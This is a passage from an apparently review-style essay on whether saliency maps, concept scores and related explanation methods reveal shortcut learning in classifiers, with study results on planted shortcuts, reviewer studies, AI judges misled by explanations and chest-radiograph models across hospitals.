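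Their remedy is to make such inputs familiar by also training the model on a copy of each text with most of its words removed and the original label kept. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, and the models became much more robust to missing words. They do not guarantee that this removes all influence of the seed. Developers can use the method when they first train a model, but it is of little use to a reviewer of a finished one, because retraining would produce a different model.

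Hase and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which words to highlight, scoring each by the erasure tests and giving each the same computing budget. Only a search method they developed consistently beat random search; popular methods such as LIME and integrated gradients did not. Direct queries raise the same concern about strange inputs, and conclusions from them are safer when the edit is more natural. Pasting a tag onto a car produces an odd picture, though probably a less odd one than covering part of the car with a blank square.

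### Varying the shortcut by degrees

Planted shortcuts avoid some of these difficulties, because the researcher knows what the model is expected to use. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network classified the backgrounds with 97% accuracy when no animal was present, so it had learned the shortcut. All the attribution methods gave importance to the background. Their maps closely resembled maps of the background alone, with similarity scores from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

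This is good evidence that maps can reveal a large shortcut the model relies on heavily. It doesn't show that maps highlight the background only when the model relies on it. In Clark and colleagues' cat and dog experiment, the maps highlighted the watermark even for networks that had never seen one in training. A better test varies how much the model relies on a feature and checks whether the attributions change accordingly.

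In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how much image classifiers relied on a coloured block added to their training images. The block had a different colour for each class. They trained a separate classifier for each share of images with the block, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then compared each classifier's accuracy on clean images with its accuracy on images that carried the block as often as its training images did. The gap widened as the block became more common.

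They then computed the average importance that each explanation method gave to real concepts, such as a smile or blond hair. This average should fall as a classifier relies more on the block. Their own method finds images that show a concept, hides the region where it appears and measures the change in the classifier's output. They compared it with TCAV and three versions of the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM), which trains a simpler model based on named concepts to imitate the original. In the table, a positive correlation means that importance moved in the expected direction.

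| Method | Celebrity faces | Objects and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| PCBM, ResNet-18 version | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| PCBM, CLIP version | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| PCBM, SigLIP version | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Only Hide and Seek tracked the classifier's reliance in both datasets. On faces, the ResNet-18 version of PCBM gave real concepts the most importance when the block was in every training image, even though they were then least necessary for classification. A reviewer relying on that explanation would therefore have had the most confidence in the worst classifier.

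The test is less favourable to explanations than the correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 suggest. Each correlation rests on 11 classifiers, and the researchers were evaluating their own method. More importantly, they measured the fall in attention to real concepts but never checked whether an explanation pointed to the block. A reviewer has only one classifier and would have to notice that its scores were low without knowing what a normal score was. Tokas and colleagues advise users to compare the ranking of concepts within a model rather than rely on individual values.

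Hide and Seek also resembles a direct query more than a traditional heatmap, which may explain why it did well. It works only for concepts with a definite location in the image, so it could not test for lighting or for scanner texture spread across the lungs. In another comparison, with 26 facial concepts, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 to 0.62 with the effects of hiding each concept using human-drawn outlines. That was the best result of any method, but scores with correlations in this range can still misrank many concepts.

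*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations could locate a planted shortcut. The classifiers used an image and a text together. In one dataset, a hospital marker printed on 6% of chest radiographs signalled an abnormal finding, and in another, a tiny corner mark on 2% of handwritten digits signalled a zero. The paper's method searches for realistic edits that change the prediction and treats the edited region as the explanation. For images on which the classifier demonstrably followed the shortcut, the overlap between the edited region and the planted mark, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was 0.84 for the radiographs and 0.97 for the digits. The best of the other methods reached 0.15 and 0.56, and multiplying the gradient by the input scored zero on both.

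The method also flags predictions in which the balance between image and text is unusual for that classifier. It caught every tested image shortcut at a threshold that raised no false alarms, but there were at most 15 images of each kind, and the shortcuts were rare. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss a common shortcut because it looks typical. At the invented hospital A, the marker appears on 95% of sick patients' radiographs, so relying on it would be normal for the model and the method might not flag it.

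They also degraded the image or the text in steps of 10% and found that attribution shifted steadily towards the intact input. They do not count this as proof of faithfulness, partly because a completely degraded input receives zero attribution by construction.

Nobody tried to hide the shortcuts in these tests from the explanations. But Adebayo and colleagues warned in 2020 that attributions are easy to manipulate, so a developer could make a model produce acceptable explanations while it still behaves unacceptably.

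## Do reviewers notice a shortcut that nobody has told them about?

Even a faithful map helps only if the reviewer recognises the shortcut in it. Most people did in the husky and wolf experiment, where the snow was easy to see and the model's errors had already given them a clue. Reviewers often have no such clue. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied that situation, first by measuring the explanations and then by asking people to judge models.

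### Planted tags, stripes and blur

They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one class. In one dataset, the model sorted hand radiographs into five age groups, and the tag appeared only on those of children who had not reached puberty. The other datasets were knee radiographs, graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

To check that a model had learned its shortcut, they took images that lacked the feature and that the model did not put in the marked class. They then added the feature and measured the share of images that the model now put in that class. They called a model reliant if this "spurious score" was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three features. The study compares only these two extremes, so it doesn't show how easy a partly learned shortcut would be to find.

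They tested four attribution methods: input gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Three measures describe how useful the resulting maps would be to a reviewer:

- For a known shortcut, they compared the reliant model's map of an image containing the feature with an ideal map that highlights only the feature. A high score is good.
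- For an unknown shortcut, they compared the reliant and normal models' maps of images without the feature. A high score is bad, because the reliant model's maps look normal.
- For false alarms, they compared the two models' maps of images with the feature. A high score is bad, because a normal model can look as faulty as a reliant one.

The scores measure visual similarity, and 1 means that two maps are identical. Adebayo and colleagues treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand radiographs:

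| Measure | Tag, guided backpropagation | Tag, other three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation | Blur, other three methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | 0.81 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.13 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Unknown shortcut | 0.75 | 0.35–0.39 | 0.64 | 0.24–0.29 |
| False alarm | 0.68 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47–0.49 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, but none of the methods could show reliance on blur, even to someone looking for it. The maps also highlighted tags that a model did not use. On the dog photographs, maps from normal models scored 0.73 to 0.81 for how closely they matched the tag-only ideal, and maps from reliant models scored 0.71 to 0.88. A reviewer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned little about whether the model relied on it. Clark and colleagues found the same problem with their watermark.

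The scores for an unknown shortcut are harder to interpret. Guided backpropagation produced very similar maps for normal models and models that relied on the shortcut, so a reviewer would have seen no sign of a problem. With the other methods the similarity was weak, so the tag had changed the maps even for images without one. Adebayo and colleagues still concluded that the maps would not reveal an unknown shortcut. That seems right for an ordinary review, because the reviewer has no shortcut-free version of the model for comparison.

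Concept scores had a different weakness because the reviewer has to choose which concepts to test. Adebayo and colleagues used TCAV to measure how much the hand model depended on the parts a radiologist would examine, such as the wrist and finger joints. These scores did not differ significantly between normal models and models that relied on a shortcut, so a reviewer who had not thought of tags would have seen nothing unusual. When the researchers also tested the tag or the stripes as a concept, TCAV detected the reliance and raised fewer false alarms than the maps, but it did not detect reliance on blur.

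They also tested a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. When a reliant model was given a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images had tags. A reviewer would see this only by choosing a tagged test image. The ranking could even falsely reassure reviewers, because the top-ranked images for reliant models came more often from the same class as the test image, which people usually take as a sign of a good explanation.

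### Two hundred people judge the models

The 200 people in the user study rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, where 5 was the strongest recommendation for deployment. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

| People saw | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
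|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the reliant model, and only when the shortcut was visible. Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the reliant model a median rating of 3 instead of 4. Those who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, so they were more cautious about both models. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered only the reliant model's rating, which suggests that they helped people a little. But 3 is the middle of the scale, so a hospital that deploys a model unless its reviewers object would still have deployed the reliant model.

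In Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 experiment, attribution maps did reveal a planted background, but the team knew which background it had planted and computed the maps on images that contained it. The 2022 tests with a known tag also went fairly well. Results were worse when the feature was blur, when the images lacked the feature, or when the reviewer didn't know what to look for.

In the 2020 study, people were less successful at detecting the shortcut than the maps were at showing it. The 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. With input gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 2 for the model with the background shortcut and 4 for a sound model. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said that the shortcut model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Participants rejected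 a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. A model with a shortcut usually predicts correctly on familiar data, so reviewers don't have that clue before deployment.

### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) objected that the 2022 measures were hard to interpret. In a simple example with artificial heatmaps, a perfect map scored 1.000 on the known-shortcut measure and pure noise scored 0.965. They proposed replacing the human reviewer with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it relies on a shortcut. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so an explanation with no information about the shortcut scores 50%.

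They planted a small square, a stripe or image-wide noise in two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes. For each of these features, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it. They trained the classifier on explanations from 140 of these models and tested it on explanations from the other 60. The table gives the range of accuracies across the three features.

| Explanation | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Three-dimensional scenes (3dshapes) |
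|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The explanations clearly contained information about the shortcut. On the three-dimensional scenes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on images that lacked the planted feature and came from a class that never had it in training. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that a person could use, and concluded that people often can't perceive the information.

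A map can therefore contain information about a shortcut that a reviewer does not detect. The classifier learned from 70 models with the shortcut and 70 without it, whereas a reviewer has a single model of unknown quality. The shortcut was also "unknown" only in a limited sense, because each classifier learned from models with the same planted feature that it later had to detect. A hospital could train such a detector for scanner texture only after it had thought of scanner texture and built models that relied on it. These findings do explain why the maps of reliant and normal models were only weakly similar in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, although people had no way of knowing what the difference meant.

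### Clinicians and a biased model

People who know the subject might do better than people rating dog classifiers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph for each patient. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each was a cause.

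Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with heatmaps and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so the clinicians had visible evidence that something was wrong. Without AI, their diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how much each kind of help changed that accuracy, in percentage points.

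| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

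These clinicians were diagnosing patients rather than reviewing a model before deployment, and each saw only three biased predictions. Someone who looked through hundreds of the model's heatmaps only to find faults would probably notice how often they highlighted the bones. Still, the result is a bad sign for harder cases, since bones outside the lungs are much easier to question than a texture inside them.

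The evidence is mixed on whether heatmaps help doctors who use a sound model. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the model's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The increase from adding the maps was not statistically significant, unlike the gain among radiologists that Hatherley and colleagues cite.

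### AI models as reviewers

Multimodal language models, which accept both images and text, could inspect many more explanations than a doctor has time for. But explanations can mislead them too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed 14 such models an image, a question and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. It then repeated the test with a written explanation that supported the answer, even when the answer was wrong. The questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there.

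| Explanation shown to the judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Ordinary justifications misled the judges about as much as arguments designed to persuade them. After seeing a plausible explanation, a judge accepted between 36% and 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect".

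Because the judges also accepted more correct answers, their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which hides most of the problem. To separate a judge's skill from its willingness to accept answers, Cai and colleagues used two quantities from signal detection theory. If $z$ is the standard normal quantile function, $W$ the share of wrong answers rejected and $C$ the share of correct answers rejected, then

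$$d' = z(W) - z(C), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(W) + z(C)].$$

A higher $d'$ means a judge is better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, and a lower $c$ means it accepts answers more readily. With the average rates in the table, a plain justification lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61. The explanations made the judges less strict without clearly changing how well they told wrong answers from correct ones.

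Generic text with no details about the image made the judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. In a separate test with 12 judges, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell from 73.0% to 57.5% with a plain justification, and to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer. A heatmap that highlights the lung might be similarly persuasive.

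Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, although Luna was misled on the separate test. Telling judges to decide conservatively, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average. The conservative instruction raised one judge's rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered another's by one point, so a team would have to test it on the model it plans to use. Cai and colleagues did not ask their judges to find shortcuts in a classifier. A reviewer model that compares many heatmaps might do better than one judging a single answer.

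### Programs that search for shortcuts

Alternatively, a program can look for suspicious patterns and a person can check what it finds. SpRAy did this in 2019 by clustering heatmaps. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tried an automatic method that cuts images into segments and treats them as possible concepts. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur. Several tools from 2026 go further, but each needs something a reviewer may not have.

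*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps from three models: the model under review, a model trained on balanced data for the same task, and a model that predicts a sensitive attribute such as the patient's sex. If the heatmaps for the reviewed model and the attribute model highlight the same regions, even after the method adjusts for what the balanced model's heatmap highlights, those regions may contain a shortcut. The method then groups images with similar patterns so that averaging does not hide a shortcut that affects only some images.

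One tool can show where a suspected shortcut appears in an image. In a test where sex was strongly correlated with fluid around the lungs in the training radiographs, the shortcut patterns were concentrated around the breast shadow and lower regions outside the lungs. Across five datasets, the fifth of the images that the tool ranked as riskiest contained substantially more than a fifth of the errors, so a reviewer could start with those images. But the user has to name the attribute in advance and have balanced data for it, so the tool does not identify which attribute to suspect.

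*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for shortcuts without a list of suspected ones. The program breaks a model's internal activity into concepts and, for each mistake the model makes, calculates which concepts would have to be stronger or weaker to correct the prediction. If a model often fails to recognize waterbirds on land, and strengthening the "water background" concept would correct this, the model is probably using the background as a shortcut.

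The method worked well for waterbirds. In portraits where hair colour was correlated with sex, none of the concepts had a correlation above 0.4 with sex. Suppressing the highest-ranked concepts still raised accuracy in the worst-performing group by up to 10.4 points, so the program had found concepts that affected the model's accuracy, even though they did not match the label people had used. The method relies on the kind of mistakes the marker model makes at hospital A, on healthy patients with a marker and sick patients without one. If every sick patient at A had a marker and no healthy patient did, the model would make no mistakes there and the program would have nothing to examine.

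For text, a program can check a suspected shortcut more directly. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run. The program keeps patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then rewrites texts to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

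They tried this on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The program rediscovered two well-known shortcuts, shared words and negations such as "never". Of ten patterns associated with a label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, so the models did not always use a correlation in the data. Using these findings to retrain the last layer raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a test set designed to expose such shortcuts. On a sentiment task, the program found patterns in the data but correctly reported that the classifier did not rely on them.

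*SPELUNKA* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. One model writes a caption for each image, another extracts the objects, descriptions and settings from it, and the program looks for associations between these and the reviewed model's answers. Nobody has to define the groups beforehand, but the search covers only what is in the captions. It would probably miss a faint scanner texture, though it could find a hospital tag or snow.

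## Chest radiographs: does looking at the right anatomy go with accuracy at another hospital?

A program can score how well a heatmap matches an expert's mask, even when a person would notice nothing wrong with the heatmap. If these scores predict a model's accuracy at another hospital, a review could work even though people are poor at spotting shortcuts. Chest radiographs are a good place to check because large collections from several hospitals are public, and radiologists have marked the disease in some of them. Some researchers have compared whole models, as a review before deployment would, and others have compared single predictions to see whether badly placed heatmaps tend to accompany wrong answers.

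### Three tasks in which the shortcut reverses

Viviano and colleagues initially believed that a good map indicates a sound model. In the 2021 version of their study, they tested this on three tasks. In each task, a shortcut predicts one label in the training data and the opposite label in the test data.

In the simplest task, the model had to classify artificial images by whether they contained one cross or two. A small box always appeared in the bottom left corner of training images with one cross and in the bottom right corner of those with two. In the test images, the corners were swapped.

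Another task was to detect an enlarged heart in radiographs from the NIH and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones came from PadChest. In the test data, these shares were reversed. The last task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back or back to front. Again, 90% of the sick patients in the training data had one view, and 90% of those in the test data had the other. A model that used only the hospital or the view would have an AUC of 0.90 on data like its training data and 0.10 on the test data.

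For each task, Viviano and colleagues trained an 18-layer network in the ordinary way and with five methods that use masks of the proper evidence:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask in every training image. The network sees intact images only at test.
- ActDiff, which they introduced, shows the network both the intact image and the shuffled one, and penalises any difference between its internal responses to the two.
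- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell from those internal responses whether the image was intact or shuffled. The main network learns to make this impossible.
- GradMask penalises input gradients outside the mask, using the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.
- RRR is the "right for the right reasons" penalty of Ross and colleagues.

With $h(x)$ for the network's internal response to image $x$, the ActDiff loss for one image is

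$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\lVert h(x_{\text{shuffled}}) - h(x)\rVert_2 .$$

If the network responded to a hospital tag outside the mask, shuffling would destroy the tag and change $h$, so the penalty would be large. Of the five methods, only GradMask and RRR compute an explanation and act on it directly. Viviano and colleagues trained ten networks with each method, using different random seeds, and compared each network's test AUC with the overlap (IoU) between its maps and the masks.

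On the artificial images, the ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUC of about 0 on data with the corners swapped. The methods that moved the maps away from the box raised accuracy, although GradMask and RRR trained unstably and never reached the best scores. The masked networks were an exception, since they learned to count the crosses even though their average map still highlighted the box.

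On the radiographs, this relationship disappeared. The table gives averages over the ten networks, with IoU computed from integrated gradients.

| Training method | Enlarged heart, AUC | Enlarged heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
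| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Of the six methods compared on the pneumonia task, ActDiff produced the most accurate networks but ranked last on its maps. It raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while IoU fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask improved the maps, more clearly when the team used input gradients (IoU rose from 0.10 to 0.17), but its networks were no better than guessing.

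The heart task is less damaging to the case for review. ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the accuracy, but masked training gave the highest AUC while improving the maps much less. Across the six averages in the table, the correlation between IoU and AUC is about 0.5 for the heart task and −0.1 for pneumonia. Six points are too few to distinguish either figure from zero. Viviano and colleagues plotted all the individual networks, found the same weak relationship, and came to doubt whether saliency maps can diagnose this kind of failure.

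### How much the three tasks can show

The masks differ in ways that affect the result. For pneumonia, they were boxes that radiologists had drawn around the disease. For the enlarged heart, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two hospitals' radiographs differ. A high IoU in that task means little more than that the map avoids the edges.

The IoU scores for pneumonia were also so low that they left little room for a correlation. If a mask covers a share $s$ of the image and a map picks the same number of pixels at random, the expected IoU is about $s/(2-s)$, or 0.05 for a mask covering a tenth of the image. An ordinary network trained on data without the view shortcut had an AUC of 0.76 but an IoU of only 0.10, so a reviewer who required a close match with the boxes would have rejected it too.

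Checking only whether a model used the lungs might have worked better than comparing its maps with the boxes. When Viviano and colleagues averaged the pneumonia maps over many images, ActDiff, adversarial training and GradMask all seemed to have moved attribution from the shoulders and abdomen towards the lungs, and all three had higher AUCs than ordinary training. A reviewer using the looser standard might therefore have approved ActDiff, while one using the boxes would not. But both would have misjudged masked training, which was much more accurate than ordinary training even though its average maps highlighted the shoulders and abdomen even more.

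One comparison in the study supports the advocates of review, although Viviano and colleagues give it little attention. They trained ordinary networks on balanced versions of the data, in which disease was unrelated to the hospital or the view. On the heart task, these networks had an IoU of 0.42, compared with 0.33 for networks trained with the shortcut. For pneumonia, the figures were 0.10 and 0.05. Input gradients and occlusion showed differences in the same direction. Learning a shortcut made the maps somewhat worse on average, but a reviewer would need a shortcut-free network for comparison to know that 0.33 was low.

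The study is also not an entirely fair test, because Viviano and colleagues computed the maps on test images, in which the shortcut had already reversed, whereas a reviewer has only familiar images. They also caution that their samples were small (between 500 and about 5,500 training images), that the shifts were extreme, and that a network can still use a misleading feature inside the mask. They call for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that maps and accuracy are unrelated.

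In the main experiments, the team chose the strength of each penalty on validation data with the same reversed shortcut as the test data. A developer with data from only one place would not have such validation data. In an appendix, the team gave the validation data the same shortcut as the training data and fixed every penalty at 1. ActDiff's AUC for pneumonia at test was then 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training, so its large gain in the main experiments had depended on having shifted data in advance.

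The same appendix shows that accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to accuracy at test. In the heart task, the six methods had AUCs between 0.93 and 0.98 on familiar data but between 0.59 and 0.78 at test. Masked training had the lowest AUC on familiar data and the highest at test, after the reversal. An explanation score that predicted test accuracy would have been useful here, but the paper doesn't report IoU for these networks.

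### Training that penalises the background

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, got better results with ISNet, a method that also trains on explanations. Like RRR, ISNet adds a penalty on misplaced attribution to the usual loss, but it computes a layer-wise relevance propagation map for every class and penalises attribution outside the lungs. The trained network needs neither maps nor masks.

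The method blocks several ways a network could keep the penalty low while still using the shortcut. A network could shrink all its attribution scores, so the penalty divides the background scores by the average score inside the lungs. It could also use a marker for pneumonia as evidence against every other class, which would keep the marker out of the pneumonia map. The penalty therefore covers the maps for all classes and counts both negative and positive scores.

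Bassi and colleagues first added shapes to the training images, using a triangle, circle or square to mark each class. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. On COVID-19 radiographs, an ordinary network's average F1 was 0.775 with the shapes in place, 0.434 without them and 0.195 when the shapes indicated the wrong classes. ISNet scored 0.775 in all three tests. Its unchanged score is stronger evidence that the shapes did not influence it than a clean heatmap would be.

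They then tested the method on shortcuts that occurred naturally in the data. The COVID-19 training data combined collections from different places, the same practice that led to the failures DeGrave and colleagues described. In the tuberculosis data, all the sick patients came from one collection and all the healthy ones from another. The external test images came from other sources.

| Model | COVID-19, external AUC | Tuberculosis, external AUC |
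|---|---|---|
| ISNet | 0.952 | 0.809 |
| Second network erases everything outside the lungs first | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| Ordinary network | 0.808 | 0.576 |
| RRR | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| GAIN (trains on Grad-CAM maps) | 0.724 | 0.676 |

ISNet was clearly the best in both tasks and had the least attribution outside the lungs. On tuberculosis images like the training data, its F1 was 0.974, slightly below the ordinary network's score of over 0.985, so anyone choosing by those scores would have preferred the ordinary network. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, reported that versions of ISNet that train faster also beat several leading models on COVID-19 radiographs from outside sources.

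GAIN trains a network to produce Grad-CAM maps with no attribution in the background, but Bassi and colleagues found that the network's answers can still depend heavily on the background. With planted shapes on the COVID-19 radiographs, its F1 fell from 0.410 to 0.306 when the shapes were removed and to 0.219 when they were misleading. A team that reviewed such a network's Grad-CAM maps would be checking only what the training had made to look right. It would learn more from a different explanation method, and still more from editing the background.

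### Whether the two studies conflict

Bassi and colleagues showed that one kind of training improves both the maps and external accuracy. Viviano and colleagues asked whether, among networks trained in different ways, those with better maps are also more accurate. The first result doesn't imply that they are, because training can change accuracy through features that an overlap score doesn't capture, and can change the maps without changing what matters for accuracy.

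Bassi and colleagues reported that only two of their eight models, ISNet and the pipeline that erases everything outside the lungs, had example heatmaps free of background attribution in the natural tasks. For COVID-19, these ranked first and second by external AUC, as an advocate of review would expect. For tuberculosis, ISNet again ranked first, but the pipeline ranked fifth, below RRR, which had visible attribution in the background. The pipeline's maps were bound to look good because it cannot use the background. Bassi and colleagues suggest that it may base its answers partly on the outline of the lungs, which the erasing makes very prominent. A reviewer would have no reason to object, because the attribution would be inside the lungs.

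Evidence on how well explanation-guided training works is mixed. In Viviano and colleagues' tests, RRR lowered AUC on the heart task and made no difference for pneumonia. It did slightly worse than ordinary training on outside COVID-19 images, but much better on tuberculosis. Bassi and colleagues attribute its weakness to input gradients, which are noisy in deep networks, and prefer layer-wise relevance propagation because its maps are cleaner. They also used masks of the whole lungs, while Viviano and colleagues used small boxes for the pneumonia task. No experiment has varied the explanation method and the masks separately, so the reason for ISNet's success is uncertain. ISNet's inventors also built and trained the models they compared it with.

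The background was a major source of error in the data Bassi and colleagues used, and training a network to ignore it helped a great deal. The same training would not help with scanner texture inside the lungs.

A study of COVID-19 models by Haynes, which did not train on explanations, also found that maps and accuracy improved together. Networks first trained on other chest radiographs lost significantly less accuracy on a new dataset than networks first trained on everyday photographs. They also depended less on areas outside the lungs, which the researchers tested by hiding parts of the image. This study, too, compares two training methods, and a developer would know which one was used without looking at a map.

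### How often a map points at the disease

A reviewer might reasonably want the attribution map to point at the disease itself, not just somewhere in the lungs. Chapagai and colleagues measured this in November 2026 for two networks trained on NIH radiographs. One was DenseNet-121, a type of convolutional network common in radiology. The other was a vision transformer, which divides the image into small patches and learns how they relate.

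Radiologists outlined 520 findings in radiographs from Stanford, and a separate group of radiologists marked the most representative point of each finding. The second group's point fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer.

The convolutional network's average AUC was only about 0.02 higher than the transformer's at Stanford and less than 0.01 higher in Hanoi, although these maps make it look like a much better model. The difference in the maps probably comes more from Grad-CAM, which was designed for convolutional networks, than from the transformer. For the transformer, Grad-CAM's estimates of how much attribution fell on the chest agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP, which agreed fairly well with each other. A reviewer who sees a badly placed map cannot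 tell directly whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

The convolutional network's maps pointed at the marked finding less often in Hanoi (32.7% of cases) than at NIH (48.7%), although its AUC was higher in Hanoi. These rates are only roughly comparable because the two sites had a different mix of findings, and the rate depended heavily on the disease. The maps pointed at an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at NIH, but at thickening of the lining around the lungs only 5.3% of the time in Hanoi. The heart is large and always in about the same place, so a map could hit it without showing much about what the network had learned.

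### Single predictions at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues mainly asked whether a heatmap can reveal that a particular prediction is wrong. They counted each pairing of a radiograph with one of up to 12 findings as a decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per network across NIH, Stanford and Hanoi. They call it a flag when a network predicts that a finding is present. Between 47% and 66% of flags were false, depending on the network and the site, so there were many errors to detect.

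They scored each map by its anatomical enrichment,

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the chest region covers}} .$$

The chest region includes the lungs and heart, with a small margin around them. If it covers half the image and contains 80% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an $E$ of 1, however large the chest appears. Correcting for the region's size matters when comparing hospitals, because some frame the chest more tightly than others.

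Before analysing the data, Chapagai and colleagues set down three hypotheses:

- Maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Maps for false flags are less concentrated on the chest than maps for correct flags.
- Adding enrichment to the network's own confidence makes it easier to detect errors at a new hospital.

The prediction about new hospitals was partly correct for the convolutional network. Its maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became less concentrated in some cases and more concentrated in others. A hospital could use such changes to notice that its data differ from the training data, but not to tell whether the network has become less reliable.

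To test the other two hypotheses, the researchers used AUC to measure how well each score separates correct flags from false ones. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and the cut-off for a flag. The combined detector also used how much the output changed when the image was mirrored. They fitted it on half of the NIH test patients and applied it unchanged everywhere else.

| Score for flagged findings | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
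|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Convolutional network, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Convolutional network, change from adding enrichment | +0.002 | −0.009 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |
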